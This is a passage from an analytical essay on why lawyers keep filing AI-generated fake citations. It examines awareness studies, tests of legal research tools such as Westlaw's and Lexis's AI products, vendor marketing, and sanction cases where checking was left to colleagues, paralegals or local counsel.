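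Aarons's plea of ignorance was also narrower than the early ones. Schwartz said he had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases, while Aarons told Reuters that he had not understood the degree to which AI could hallucinate. One of the justices found even this hard to believe, given how often the problem is in the news. But lawyers who learn from news reports that chatbots invent cases may still not learn to distrust a chatbot's summary of their own documents.

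### Whether informed people check

If ignorance is the main cause, people who learn about the risk should start checking. Researchers at Boston University tested this with students, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. They warned the students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then asked them to use it for related tasks. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify its output on that task. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers.

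The students' explanations suggest why the results differed. Some said they already trusted AI to do mathematics, and some said they checked less often because of the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate real deadlines. One of the researchers, Chi B. Vu, concluded that competing pressures and trust in AI at certain tasks had overridden the message. Scientific American does not report how many students took part or how large the effects were. The warning about summaries may therefore have increased checking only slightly, and a small study could have missed a real effect on the mathematics task.

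The result for summaries supports the ignorance explanation, and summarising sources is closer to legal work than mathematics is. The result also suggests that a warning works best when it is about the task at hand, which fits the cases of Mostafavi and Aarons. But the students had only just read the warning, whereas a lawyer may have heard about *Mata* at a training course two years before a deadline. The experiment does not show how long the effect lasts.

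*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, that measured how much people rely on AI output after a warning, but not whether they check it. A warning in advance lowered participants' trust in AI-generated information in general, but it did not significantly reduce the influence of a particular misleading article on their reasoning. A short disclaimer that AI-generated information may mislead had no effect. People can evidently accept that AI is unreliable and still be misled by a particular AI-generated text.

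The other study is Kıyak and colleagues' randomised trial with medical students, summarised in *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*. Standard warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong did not meaningfully change the diagnoses of students who received feedback labelled as coming from ChatGPT. These students gave the feedback little weight to begin with, so the warnings had little room to change their diagnoses, and the result does not show that they ignored the risk.

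The most direct evidence on law comes from a survey of students in India, which John and colleagues ran alongside their test of the three tools. The anonymous online survey asked ten questions of 380 undergraduate law students from several types of university. Of these, 160 had repeatedly come across fake AI-generated citations, 140 had occasionally and 80 never had. Students with repeated encounters averaged 4.2 on a five-point scale of how often they manually checked AI-generated citations, compared with 2.8 for those with none.

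The researchers suggest that students learn to check from bad experiences, but acknowledge that they cannot establish this. The survey was cross-sectional, with each student questioned only once, so it cannot show whether the bad experiences or the checking came first. The influence could easily run the other way, because students who always look up citations will find many fakes, while those who never do will seldom discover one and will honestly report never having met any. Other differences between the groups could also matter. Older students, for example, may have both used AI more and learned better research habits. A survey that followed the same students over time, or an experiment that exposed some of them to a fake citation, could separate these possibilities.

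The scores are also self-reported. Law students know they are supposed to check, so they may overstate how often they do, and those who clearly remember a fake citation may overstate more than others. The study used a convenience sample, so the averages may not hold for Indian law students in general, let alone for practising lawyers.

The survey also found that 81.6% of the students, or about 310 of 380, knew that submitting hallucinated cases to an Indian court can lead to consequences for contempt of court. John and colleagues do not report how often these students checked AI output compared with the rest, but about 200 of the 380 said they cross-checked it only "sometimes". Since the two groups add up to about 510, at least 130 students must belong to both. At least two in five of the students who knew about the penalty therefore said they checked only sometimes.

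This is weaker evidence than a similar finding about lawyers would be, because a student who uses AI to prepare for a class does not risk contempt. It does show that many people have not made checking a habit, even though they know that AI output can be false and that filing it can bring a penalty. Formal training in the ethical use of AI might help, and 71.1% of the students reported having had none. But the survey did not test whether trained students check more.

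Some practising lawyers have kept filing false citations after a personal warning. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had learned that he had cited a made-up precedent and promised not to repeat the mistake. According to a concurring justice quoted by Scientific American, he then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence". He may have thought the first invented case was a rare error, but he could no longer have believed that his research method returned only real cases.

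## Trust in AI tools sold to lawyers

A lawyer who knows that ChatGPT invents cases may still trust an AI product built for legal research. That trust is more reasonable than believing that a chatbot is a search engine. US lawyers have relied for decades on Westlaw and Lexis, where they can read the full text of a decision and see whether later courts have overruled it. The companies that own these databases, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, now sell AI tools alongside them. A lawyer who has never found a fake case on Westlaw has some reason to expect that its AI won't invent cases either.

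If this explanation is right, publicity about ChatGPT does little to make these lawyers check their output, because they think they have already followed the advice by using a different tool. Courts occasionally accept such trust as an excuse, as a California court did for the lawyer who had relied on Bloomberg Law. But lawyers can also misuse this excuse, as when the Louisiana lawyer blamed Westlaw for her invented citations and later agreed that they had not come from there.

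### How retrieval-augmented generation works

The main technical reason to expect more of legal-specific tools is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). First, the software searches a database of cases, statutes or commentary for passages that resemble the user's question. It may match keywords, or it may compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the texts they represent have similar meanings. Second, it adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt along with the question. Third, the model writes an answer from this material, usually with links to the documents.

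*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to an open-book exam. When a lawyer asks what year an obscure case was decided, the software looks up the decision first, so the model can read the year instead of guessing. This should also make invented cases rarer. But the retrieved passages only influence the answer, so the model can still state things they don't support.

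The search can introduce errors because passages with similar wording may be legally unrelated. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, its answer relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. The search can also return outdated law. Another answer presented a California decision, *Arturo D.*, as good law while citing the case that had overruled it.

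A tool can also make errors when it writes its answer, even if its search has found the right case. A judicial opinion sets out the parties' arguments and the lower court's reasoning as well as the court's own conclusion, and a model can confuse them. One answer from Westlaw's tool wrongly attributed to a court the recognition of users' intellectual property in a video game, when the court was only describing what the game's owner had announced. Another stated that the Supreme Court had found a broadcasting policy arbitrary, when it had held the opposite.

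When the database contains no suitable case, the tool should say so. Researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it offered a real opinion by another judge. *Commit or Abstain?* measured a similar tendency in six general-purpose models. Each model read an extract in which a court cited a case, then chose from a list the holding for which the court had cited it. In 1,670 items, the researchers had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". The models still picked a listed holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Most of the models were inexpensive and set to do little reasoning, and the test involved no search, so the rates don't carry over to commercial products. But a search tool with the same tendency would cite an unsuitable case when it found no suitable one.

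### The 2024 test of Westlaw and Lexis

Magesh's team tested three commercial tools on 202 legal research questions between March and May 2024, and published the final study in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025. The tools were Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches Thomson Reuters' practice guides. For comparison, the team tested GPT-4 without a database. The questions covered general legal research, recent or regional differences in the law, simple facts about cases, and false premises that a good answer would correct. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not select ones that the tools were known to fail. They scored every answer by hand.

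"Hallucination-Free?", a study of AI legal research tools, counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's tool on about 33%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI gave an accurate, properly supported answer 65% of the time and Westlaw's tool 42%. Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete answer, or none, to more than 60% of the questions.

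Most of the examples that the researchers published involve real cases that the tool had misdescribed or that no longer applied, so these rates do not mean that a third of Westlaw's answers contained invented cases. A lawyer who trusted the tools to cite real cases would therefore usually have been right, but the tools often described those cases incorrectly.

The figures are also out of date. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, and the models behind these products have improved greatly since. The researchers deliberately used challenging questions and did not intend the results to estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use.

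### Newer tests

Later tests have covered different tasks or different products, so none directly updates the range of 17% to 33%. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested the tools that Westlaw and Lexis sell for comparing the laws of all 50 states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and took the correct answers from tables that US Department of Labor attorneys spend more than six months compiling. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool reported hundreds of laws that apparently did not exist, while Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the laws that did exist.

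The answer key also had mistakes. The researchers tested STARA, a research tool some of them had helped build, and found that 135 of its 181 apparent false reports were real laws that the government attorneys had missed. They did not check the commercial tools as thoroughly, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. But in a sample of three questions, only five of the Westlaw tool's 47 apparent false reports proved correct, so a better answer key would probably not have raised its score much. Surveying 50 states is also a different task from finding support for one argument in a brief.

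In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published a broader test, *VLAIR*. It put 200 US legal research questions to three legal-specific tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT, and compared their results with those of lawyers working without generative AI. All four products scored within four points of each other and did at least as well as the lawyers, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi reported that its product was 80% accurate, compared with 71% for the lawyers, and was 8% more likely than ChatGPT to cite valid primary law.

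The Vals results are some reason to trust these tools, since the realistic alternative is a lawyer who also makes mistakes. They are a weaker reason to trust a tool because it is sold to lawyers, since ChatGPT did nearly as well overall. Users of the best-known products can learn very little from the results because, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out, the market leaders were missing. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor had taken part and then did not want its results made public.

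Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight experimental systems on European data protection law and a French-language civil code. None was a commercial product, and some used old models. They counted an answer as hallucinated if the reference material contradicted or failed to support at least one of its claims. The best system hallucinated in 20% of its answers on data protection and 8% (14 of 168) on the civil code. The worst hallucinated in nearly half of its answers. Of the best system's 14 hallucinated answers on the civil code, 11 contained only one bad claim. Its answers averaged between seven and eight claims, so a lawyer who checked one or two claims in a hallucinated answer would usually have found nothing wrong.

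A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described similar errors, saying that the Westlaw and Lexis AI tools produce text that sounds reasonable but often cite cases that do not support it. In the lawyer's example, an answer about temporary insanity in Missouri misstated the case it cited.

### What vendors promised

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, said its CoCounsel product "does not make up facts", and a Thomson Reuters executive said RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues objected that LexisNexis's claim was true only in the narrowest sense, because its links led to real documents. A tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would meet that standard.

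The companies claimed less in their caveats than in their advertising. In 2024 LexisNexis wrote that "our promise is not perfection", but still maintained that its linked citations were free of hallucinations. Its tool also carried the warning that the Washington lawyer in 404 Media's collection had ignored. Read strictly, the advertising promised only that lawyers would not need to check whether the cited sources existed, but a busy lawyer could easily take it as a promise that the whole answer was reliable.

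Vendors still market their AI tools to lawyers as reliable. *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms*, a buying guide by Ju, describes Thomson Reuters' standard as "Fiduciary-Grade AI". The company has also built its own benchmark, in which experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks. Alexander (2026), writing for the company in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, acknowledges that the choice of tasks determines what counts as good performance, which is a good reason to want tests that the seller did not design.

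It is harder to show that marketing caused any lawyer to skip verification. None of the lawyers in the cases below is reported to have quoted a vendor's promise, and they gave vaguer reasons for trusting the tools.

### James Johnson and Ghostwriter Legal

James Johnson, a court-appointed lawyer in Alabama, drafted a filing with Ghostwriter Legal, a Microsoft Word add-on that ran on ChatGPT, and the filing contained false citations. *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025) describes his explanation to the court. Johnson was at an out-of-state hospital with a relative recovering from surgery when he learned that the court had moved up a conference in his client's case, and he then drafted the filing. He said he had known that tools like ChatGPT were unreliable but did not expect the same of other legal AI tools.

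Judge Terry Moorer was unimpressed because Ghostwriter Legal's own information made clear that ChatGPT was its default AI program. Lawyers and software companies call such a product a wrapper, an interface built on someone else's general-purpose model. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a debate over whether law firms are paying for more than a user interface on top of a model like GPT-4. Some wrappers add security, a case database or citation checks, but a lawyer cannot tell which ones do from the word "legal" in a product's name.

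Johnson's account supports the trust explanation only in part. He said he chose Ghostwriter Legal because it appeared automatically in Word's sidebar, while Fastcase, a research service the state bar provides, required a separate browser window. Switching between programs with a laptop touchpad was "tedious". Checking the citations in Fastcase would have required the same switching, so inconvenience may explain the missing check as well as the choice of tool. His misplaced trust made skipping the check seem safe. In October 2025 Moorer found Johnson's reliance on AI "tantamount to bad faith" and fined him $5,000. Johnson told Ars Technica that the court had made "plainly erroneous findings of fact" and that the sanctions were on appeal.

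### State Farm's lawyers and Irys

In August 2026 another lawyer explained that she had thought her software was checking her citations. Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga had sued several parties, including her insurer, State Farm, after fire and water damage to her Los Angeles County home. Her lawyers found nonexistent cases, quotations and holdings in State Farm's motions. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* reports that Jacquelene Robinson, one of the insurer's outside lawyers, then confirmed in a court filing that seven case citations across eight filings "simply didn't exist". Robinson had used a legal AI tool called Irys, and wrote that she had mistakenly thought it was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription and "performed an internal cite check".

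Robinson's claim differs from that of Johnson, who said he had not expected a legal tool to make things up. A lawyer in Robinson's position could know that AI invents cases and still file them because she believes software has already checked each citation against a reliable database. Such a check would probably have caught the seven invented cases, though perhaps not the false quotations.

Robinson's belief had some basis. According to Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Irys's current documentation describes a cite-check function. But that function is separate from the case search, which uses CourtListener, a free database, and the company promotes Irys as an alternative to Westlaw that needs no Westlaw subscription. Brinsa notes that this does not establish which version or features Robinson used. She also gave her explanation only after opposing counsel had found the errors.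 Still, it is consistent with the spread of false citations over eight filings, which a lapse on a single day would explain less well.

Other lawyers have been unsure what software their firms had. In the *Cassata* litigation in New York, a junior lawyer used AI for a brief and did not check the result. Her supervisor believed the firm had recently obtained an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. Lawyers may be even more inclined to trust a tool their own employer provides. The association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* reports that in February 2025 a Wyoming judge sanctioned three lawyers from Morgan & Morgan, a very large injury firm, over eight fabricated cases from the firm's in-house tool, MX2.law.

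### *United States v. Farris*

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit judges first suspected AI use because a brief's electronic file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is now Westlaw's AI platform. Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer with 40 years in practice, was representing John Farris at public expense in an appeal against his sentence. Howe had told a staff member to upload trial court documents to CoCounsel and create a first draft, which Howe then spent six hours adding to. He repeated the process for the reply brief.

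Every authority the judges questioned was real, but three quotations were not. The briefs also said the court had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld the sentence. They cited *United States v. Anthony* as a case where nothing showed that the defendant had supervised anyone, although that defendant had conceded supervising someone. Reading the two decisions would have exposed both errors and probably taken much less than six hours.

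The court, citing Magesh's study, warned lawyers to learn how a tool can fail, even one from "trusted legal technology providers". Howe said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel and had never used it this way for an appeal; he did not claim to have trusted Westlaw's name. That explains why he might not have known what errors to expect, but unfamiliarity is normally a reason to check more. The judges credited his candour but removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

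A New York federal court dealt with a similar admission in *Mercante v. Tarzia* in October 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the person who wrote the filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Cases involving AI tools sold to lawyers are probably a minority of those that come to light. Afane's team attributes most reported fabrications to consumer chatbots, and Pfefferkorn's figures for tools show a similar pattern. But these counts favour errors that are easy to spot. When a tool linked to a real database makes an error, it tends to cite a real authority but describe it wrongly, and judges and opponents may blame that on poor lawyering. By October 2026, 933 of the 2,203 matters in the Charlotin database involved a real authority cited for something it did not support.

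### Whether better tools reduce harm

Legal-specific tools could reduce the number of errors that reach a court even if trust in them leads lawyers to check less. That number depends on how often the tool makes mistakes and what share of them the lawyer misses. If a new tool makes half as many errors as the old one, more errors will remain in filings only if the share that lawyers miss more than doubles.

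The result therefore depends on how careful the lawyer was before. A lawyer who never checked can only gain from a better tool. One who used to catch 80% of errors would let more through with the better tool only if that rate fell below 60%, but for one who used to catch 95%, the threshold is 90%. A small loss of vigilance among careful lawyers could therefore cancel a large technical improvement, and psychologists have found that people become less vigilant when errors are rare. The published tests measure only the tools' mistakes, so they can't show whether this is happening.

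A false account of a real case is likely to go undetected longer than an invented case, and could mislead a judge before anyone notices. A tool that replaced many invented cases with fewer misdescribed ones could therefore embarrass lawyers less without harming their clients any less.

Tools could avoid the trade-off by directing lawyers to check the answers most likely to be wrong. *Commit or Abstain?* tested a system that accepted a model's choice of holding only when a second, cheaper model agreed, and sent the rest to a human reviewer. This roughly halved the wrong citations, from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, but raised the share of items sent for review unnecessarily from 3.0% to 12.7%. A lawyer who checked only the flagged items would still have filed a wrong citation on nearly one item in ten.

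## Checking left to juniors, contract lawyers and co-counsel

Lawyers often produce court filings in teams. An assistant does the research, a partner edits the draft, another firm adds a section, and the lawyer who signs may have written none of it. Having more readers should reduce errors, but only if they check the citations. If three lawyers each have an independent, even chance of noticing a false citation, one in eight false citations will reach the court. If all three skip the check because each assumes another has done it, every false citation will.

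According to the delegation explanation, many signing lawyers know that AI invents cases and that courts punish lawyers for citing them, but don't check because they believe the draft came from a person who had done the research. 404 Media found that lawyers who are caught most often blame an assistant, so this explanation needs testing against emails and drafts. Even when it is true, it doesn't explain why the person who used the AI also failed to check.

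### What supervisors must do

The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, cover supervision in Rules 5.1 and 5.3. Rule 5.1 requires lawyers who manage or supervise other lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that those lawyers follow the professional rules. Managers and supervisors are also responsible for a subordinate's breach if they ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. Rule 5.3 imposes similar duties toward nonlawyers, such as paralegals, including those who work outside the firm.

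Because both rules require "reasonable efforts", a partner who hires carefully, trains staff and reviews their work from time to time may satisfy them without opening every case a junior cites. Rule 11 is stricter because it applies to whoever signs the filing, and the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the signer's responsibility is "nondelegable". A lawyer can therefore supervise reasonably and still violate Rule 11 by signing a brief that somebody else researched badly.

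### Paralegals and hired drafters

In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a California appeal decided in July 2026 and excerpted at length in Reason, a lawyer and a paralegal each thought the other had checked the quotations that AI had added to a brief. The lawyer, Floyd, had used AI to add them during breaks in another trial, and some were fictitious. He said he had asked his paralegal to verify them. She had verified an earlier draft, but after "a brief exchange" she believed he had already checked the additions.

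The court accepted that Floyd had not meant to mislead anyone, though it found both accounts vague about how the misunderstanding arose. It held that his plan would have been improper even if it had worked. Guidance from the State Bar of California requires a lawyer to review AI output before filing, and Floyd had never intended that he or any other lawyer would read the cases. The court ordered him to pay $1,500.

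A careful paralegal would probably have caught the fictitious quotations, so the ruling makes more sense for checking whether cases support the argument. It also leaves less room for the misunderstanding Floyd described, because a lawyer who must read the cases personally cannot assume that the paralegal has done it. Floyd had a further reason to read them, because the quotations stated exactly the point he wanted to make and he had found nothing like them when he researched the same issue in the trial court.

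Nine days earlier, in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery had reached a similar conclusion about a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, who had attributed unverified AI text to a paralegal's review. Will wrote that lawyers cannot meet their duties "by relying on a paralegal, much less on an artificial intelligence program". Reliance on the paralegal does not explain why, the day after his opponents exposed the errors, the partner filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks from the invented statements of law but kept the statements.

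Some lawyers hire outside drafters, whose working methods they have even less chance to observe. The Hawaii lawyer whom a court fined $100 had paid a lawyer by the day to write the brief. 404 Media quoted the Hawaii lawyer describing the drafter as "someone I had previously worked with and trusted", but the Hawaii lawyer did not know whether the drafter had used AI. An Arizona lawyer said much the same of a brief writer who was "experienced and credentialed". A staff attorney had supervised that writer, yet the judge found most of the authorities in the case fabricated, misleading or unsupported.

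The Florida lawyer who relied on a contract paralegal had taken an appeal without pay and hired the paralegal at his own expense because he realised that he knew little about appellate work. His account is plausible, but a lawyer who hires help to make up for inexperience is also less likely to spot mistakes in the work. A specialist might notice that a quotation sounds wrong or that a supposedly important case is unfamiliar, while a lawyer new to the field can find the errors only by looking up the citations.

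### An outline passed between two firms

The best-documented failure of this kind is *Lacey v. State Farm*, a dispute over an insurance claim. Large teams from two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff. In April 2025 they filed a ten-page brief with Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to settle disputes over evidence. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. Wilner's order in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) includes sworn statements from three of the lawyers, so readers can trace how the brief passed between them.

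Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for a trial due to start on April 14 when he emailed K&L Gates an outline of the brief on April 9. He had researched it partly with CoCounsel, Google's Gemini and Westlaw's AI tool, but did not mention this. Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, wrote the draft, looking up additional cases on Westlaw and verifying each of them. He did not verify the cases in Copeland's outline, because he had once worked at Ellis George, respected its standards and believed the outline was "already cite checked".

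Ryan Keech, a K&L Gates partner, read the draft on April 12 and commented on its general argument. The next day Copeland approved the text and said his firm would finalise and file it. Keech "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that this would include checking the citations. Copeland "assumed" that somebody had checked them, and they filed on April 14.

Wilner saw no reason to doubt these statements, and they fit the surviving outline. Vahedy's conduct is the most telling, because he checked the citations he was responsible for and trusted the ones that came from a senior lawyer. Neither laziness nor ignorance of how to verify a case explains that pattern well.

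The information needed to prevent the error was also split between the firms. Copeland knew he had used AI, had read the State Bar's guidance, and understood that he had to double-check AI output, but he was not writing the brief. The people writing it did not know that any of it came from AI. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using such tools until they had completed training, and neither Keech nor Vahedy had access, but that restriction could not stop AI-generated citations from arriving by email. The supervision rules also fit the situation poorly because neither partner worked under the other.

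Trust in a colleague does not explain the second filing. Within hours, Wilner emailed the lawyers that he could not confirm two of the authorities. They removed those two, thanked him for catching them, and submitted a revised brief that still contained about half a dozen AI errors. Keech admitted that by then any earlier check had obviously failed, but he had felt confident that the problem was limited to those two authorities. Wilner considered the resubmission perhaps the worst part of what he called a "collective debacle". He threw out the briefs, denied the plaintiff the evidence she was seeking, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100.

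### Signing what others wrote

A lawyer outside a court's bar can usually ask permission to appear there for a single case. The court normally requires a local member of its bar, known as local counsel, to join the case. Local counsel may do little more than advise on the court's rules, but their name often goes on every filing.

In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Wyoming case about a hoverboard that allegedly caught fire, Rudwin Ayala, a lawyer at Morgan & Morgan, drafted motions in limine, which are requests to exclude evidence from trial. He uploaded the draft to the firm's in-house AI tool with instructions such as "add more case law regarding motions in limine". Eight of the nine cases in the result did not exist. The document carried the electronic signatures of Ayala, his supervising partner Michael Morgan, and Taly Goody, the local counsel, who had her own practice. Neither Morgan nor Goody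 had seen it before Ayala filed it.

In the *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming, 2025), Judge Kelly Rankin removed Ayala from the case, fined him $3,000, and fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each. Neither Morgan nor Goody claimed that Ayala had signed for them without permission. Rankin thought Morgan's reliance on an experienced colleague "understandable", but held that making no inquiry at all can never be reasonable. He added that the question would have been harder to decide if the two had made some inquiry.

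Rankin could draw on a long line of rulings, some from the 1980s, about lawyers who trusted their colleagues too much. In one of the more recent, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina fined local counsel $2,500 for acting as a "rubber stamp" for an out-of-state lawyer on a request for legal fees. The request was filed in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, so lawyers were evidently signing unexamined documents even before AI could write them.

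An Oregon federal court took a different view of local counsel's duties in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs containing 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations. The lead lawyer, Brigandi, was from out of state and worked for free. The local counsel, Murphy, mostly advised on a possible settlement. Murphy argued that he had taken no part in the briefs and that nobody had told him to check Brigandi's work.

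The judge, Mark Clarke, partly agreed. He wrote that local counsel ordinarily need not confirm the other lawyer's citations, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026). But the court's rules required Murphy to "meaningfully participate" in the case, and Clarke had already told him to help ensure that Brigandi followed the rules. Murphy also had "serious concerns" about Brigandi and the client. He asked the state bar about withdrawing, then decided to wait until the briefing was over, and reviewed nothing in the meantime. Clarke ordered him to pay 15% of the other side's fees, which came to $14,205.66.

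Murphy's case therefore supports the delegation explanation less than it first appears to. Morgan and Goody said they trusted Ayala, but Murphy distrusted Brigandi and still left the work to him. That looks more like a decision to avoid trouble by not getting involved in the case.

Local counsel who receive a filing shortly before the deadline can do little except sign or refuse. In the Delaware federal case from November 2026, the magistrate judge found that all three lawyers had violated professional rules but fined only two. The third, local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, Law360 reported. Local counsel would have trouble working out from *Wadsworth*, *Couvrette* and this ruling how much they must check.

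### Research supplied by the client

Clients can now produce research that looks professional, and some lawyers file it. Michael Cohen's lawyer didn't realise that his client had found the cases he filed. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, which the English High Court decided together with *Ayinde*, the solicitor knew that the research was his client's.

Hamad Al-Haroun was suing two financial companies for £89.4 million. He and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, each filed a witness statement to support a request about a deadline. Their statements and letters to the court cited 45 authorities. Eighteen of these did not exist, and many of the others were irrelevant or did not contain the quoted words. The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) records that Al-Haroun had used public AI tools, search engines and other online sources, and had complete confidence in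 the results. Hussain copied citations from this research into his own statement without verifying them.

Hussain's own barrister told the court that relying on a client's research was "the very last thing any solicitor should do". Hussain had none of the usual reasons to trust the research, since Al-Haroun had no professional reputation to protect and no legal training to help him recognise a fake. Hussain admitted the error and reported himself to his regulator, but the judgment contains no explanation of why he relied on the research. He may have welcomed free research, or he may have found it awkward to question a client with so much at stake.

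A barrister had also seen the papers and advised against making the request, but did not point out that any of the authorities were fake. Hussain's side offered this in mitigation. It suggests that the fakes were not obvious, but the barrister may have read the documents only to judge whether the request would succeed.

### Whether trusting a colleague is reasonable

Morgan (2025), in *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause*, made the most careful case for relying on a colleague. Ayala had 15 years' experience, had been a partner at another firm and had run the *Wadsworth* case for nearly a year. The firm's reviews of his work had raised no concerns. Because he was the lead lawyer, it was not unusual for him to file a motion that Morgan had not read. Morgan argued that nobody could reasonably have foreseen that such a person would file a motion without trying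 at all to ensure it was accurate.

Senior lawyers have good reasons not to recheck delegated work. Delegation saves money only if the senior lawyer does not repeat the junior's work, and clients would object to paying twice for the same research. A colleague's past work is also evidence of reliability, and Rankin noted that all of Ayala's other filings in the case appeared to cite real cases. Before AI, a colleague's errors were rarely inventions. The law centre that employed the barrister in *Ayinde* never checked the citations in barristers' work. Its chief executive said it had not occurred to him that a barrister would rely on cases that did not exist, and for most of his career it would have been sensible to assume that none would.

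However, AI has made a polished draft weaker evidence of the work behind it. Lawyers once had to find a case before they could cite its volume and page and quote from it, unless they were willing to commit fraud. A draft full of precise citations was therefore fairly good evidence that someone had done research, and a supervisor could judge its quality from a quick read. An AI tool can now produce the same draft in a minute without any research. A colleague's record is also less informative, because it reflects how they used to work. Ayala said that he had never before used AI in this way, so Morgan could not infer from his 15 years of sound motions that this one was sound.

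A reviewer can still spot some fake citations by their format. Rankin pointed out that the fake cases in *Wadsworth* lacked page references for the points they supported, and gave only a year where a citation copied from Westlaw or Lexis would have shown the full date. Morgan or Goody could have noticed this without knowing anything about AI. But these signs are unreliable, since an AI tool can easily supply a page number and a full date.

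The English court saw no difference in principle between relying on AI research and relying on a trainee's work, for which a lawyer has always been responsible. The comparison is right about who is accountable, but it gives little guidance on how often a supervisor needs to check. If drafts that read well are now more likely to contain invented material, the same duty requires more checking than it used to.

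Morgan also said he would have required full verification if he had known that Ayala was using AI. Lawyers have a strong incentive to say this afterwards, but *Lacey* suggests that it could be true of some. Telling colleagues which parts of a draft came from AI takes almost no effort, and in both cases it would have given someone a specific reason to check. Disclosure would not have helped Floyd, who knew where his quotations came from.

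### Who learns from the sanction

A signer who did not use AI can learn only about signing from a sanction. Goody told the court that she does not use AI in her practice. Her fine gives her a reason to read what she signs or refuse to sign it, as Rankin advised. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a column in the *Wyoming Bar Journal*, Gifford (2025) read the decision as a warning to local counsel.

Murphy told the Oregon court that he would never again serve there as local counsel for an out-of-state lawyer. That protects him from further sanctions, but it does not ensure that anyone will check the next out-of-state lawyer's citations.

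The person who used the AI may learn even less. A court can fine the signer or remove them from the case, as an Alabama federal court did to a lawyer in *Johnson v. Dunn*, but a hired drafter who signs nothing is often outside the proceedings. In the Hawaii case, the court reportedly fined the lawyer who filed the brief, while the drafter was in New York. Sanctions will affect such drafters only if the lawyers who hire them change what they ask for. ABA Journal's *'Don't blame your associate' for your AI mistakes or hallucinations* (2026) reports that the Texas judge Roy Ferguson told lawyers at the 2026 ABA Techshow, a legal technology conference, not to blame their staff, associates or clerks. That is sound advice about candour, but lawyers who follow it still have to change how their staff work.

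The Texas lawyer whose clerk had used AI without telling him then banned AI in his office and began requiring a printout of every case cited in a draft, with the relevant passage marked. The printouts are the better safeguard, because a clerk can quietly ignore a ban but will struggle to print a case that does not exist. They need to come from a legal database, though, because ChatGPT can also invent the text of a case, as it did for the lawyers in *Mata*.

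Firms are better placed than individual signers to make such changes, and some courts have penalized the firms. In *Lacey*, Wilner believed the individual lawyers' apologies and imposed no penalty on them, but he made the two firms pay. He agreed that those lawyers would not repeat the mistake, but thought deterring the rest of the profession required more. In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, an Illinois court ordered a law firm to pay $49,500 and the lawyer $10,000, the UIC Law Library reported.

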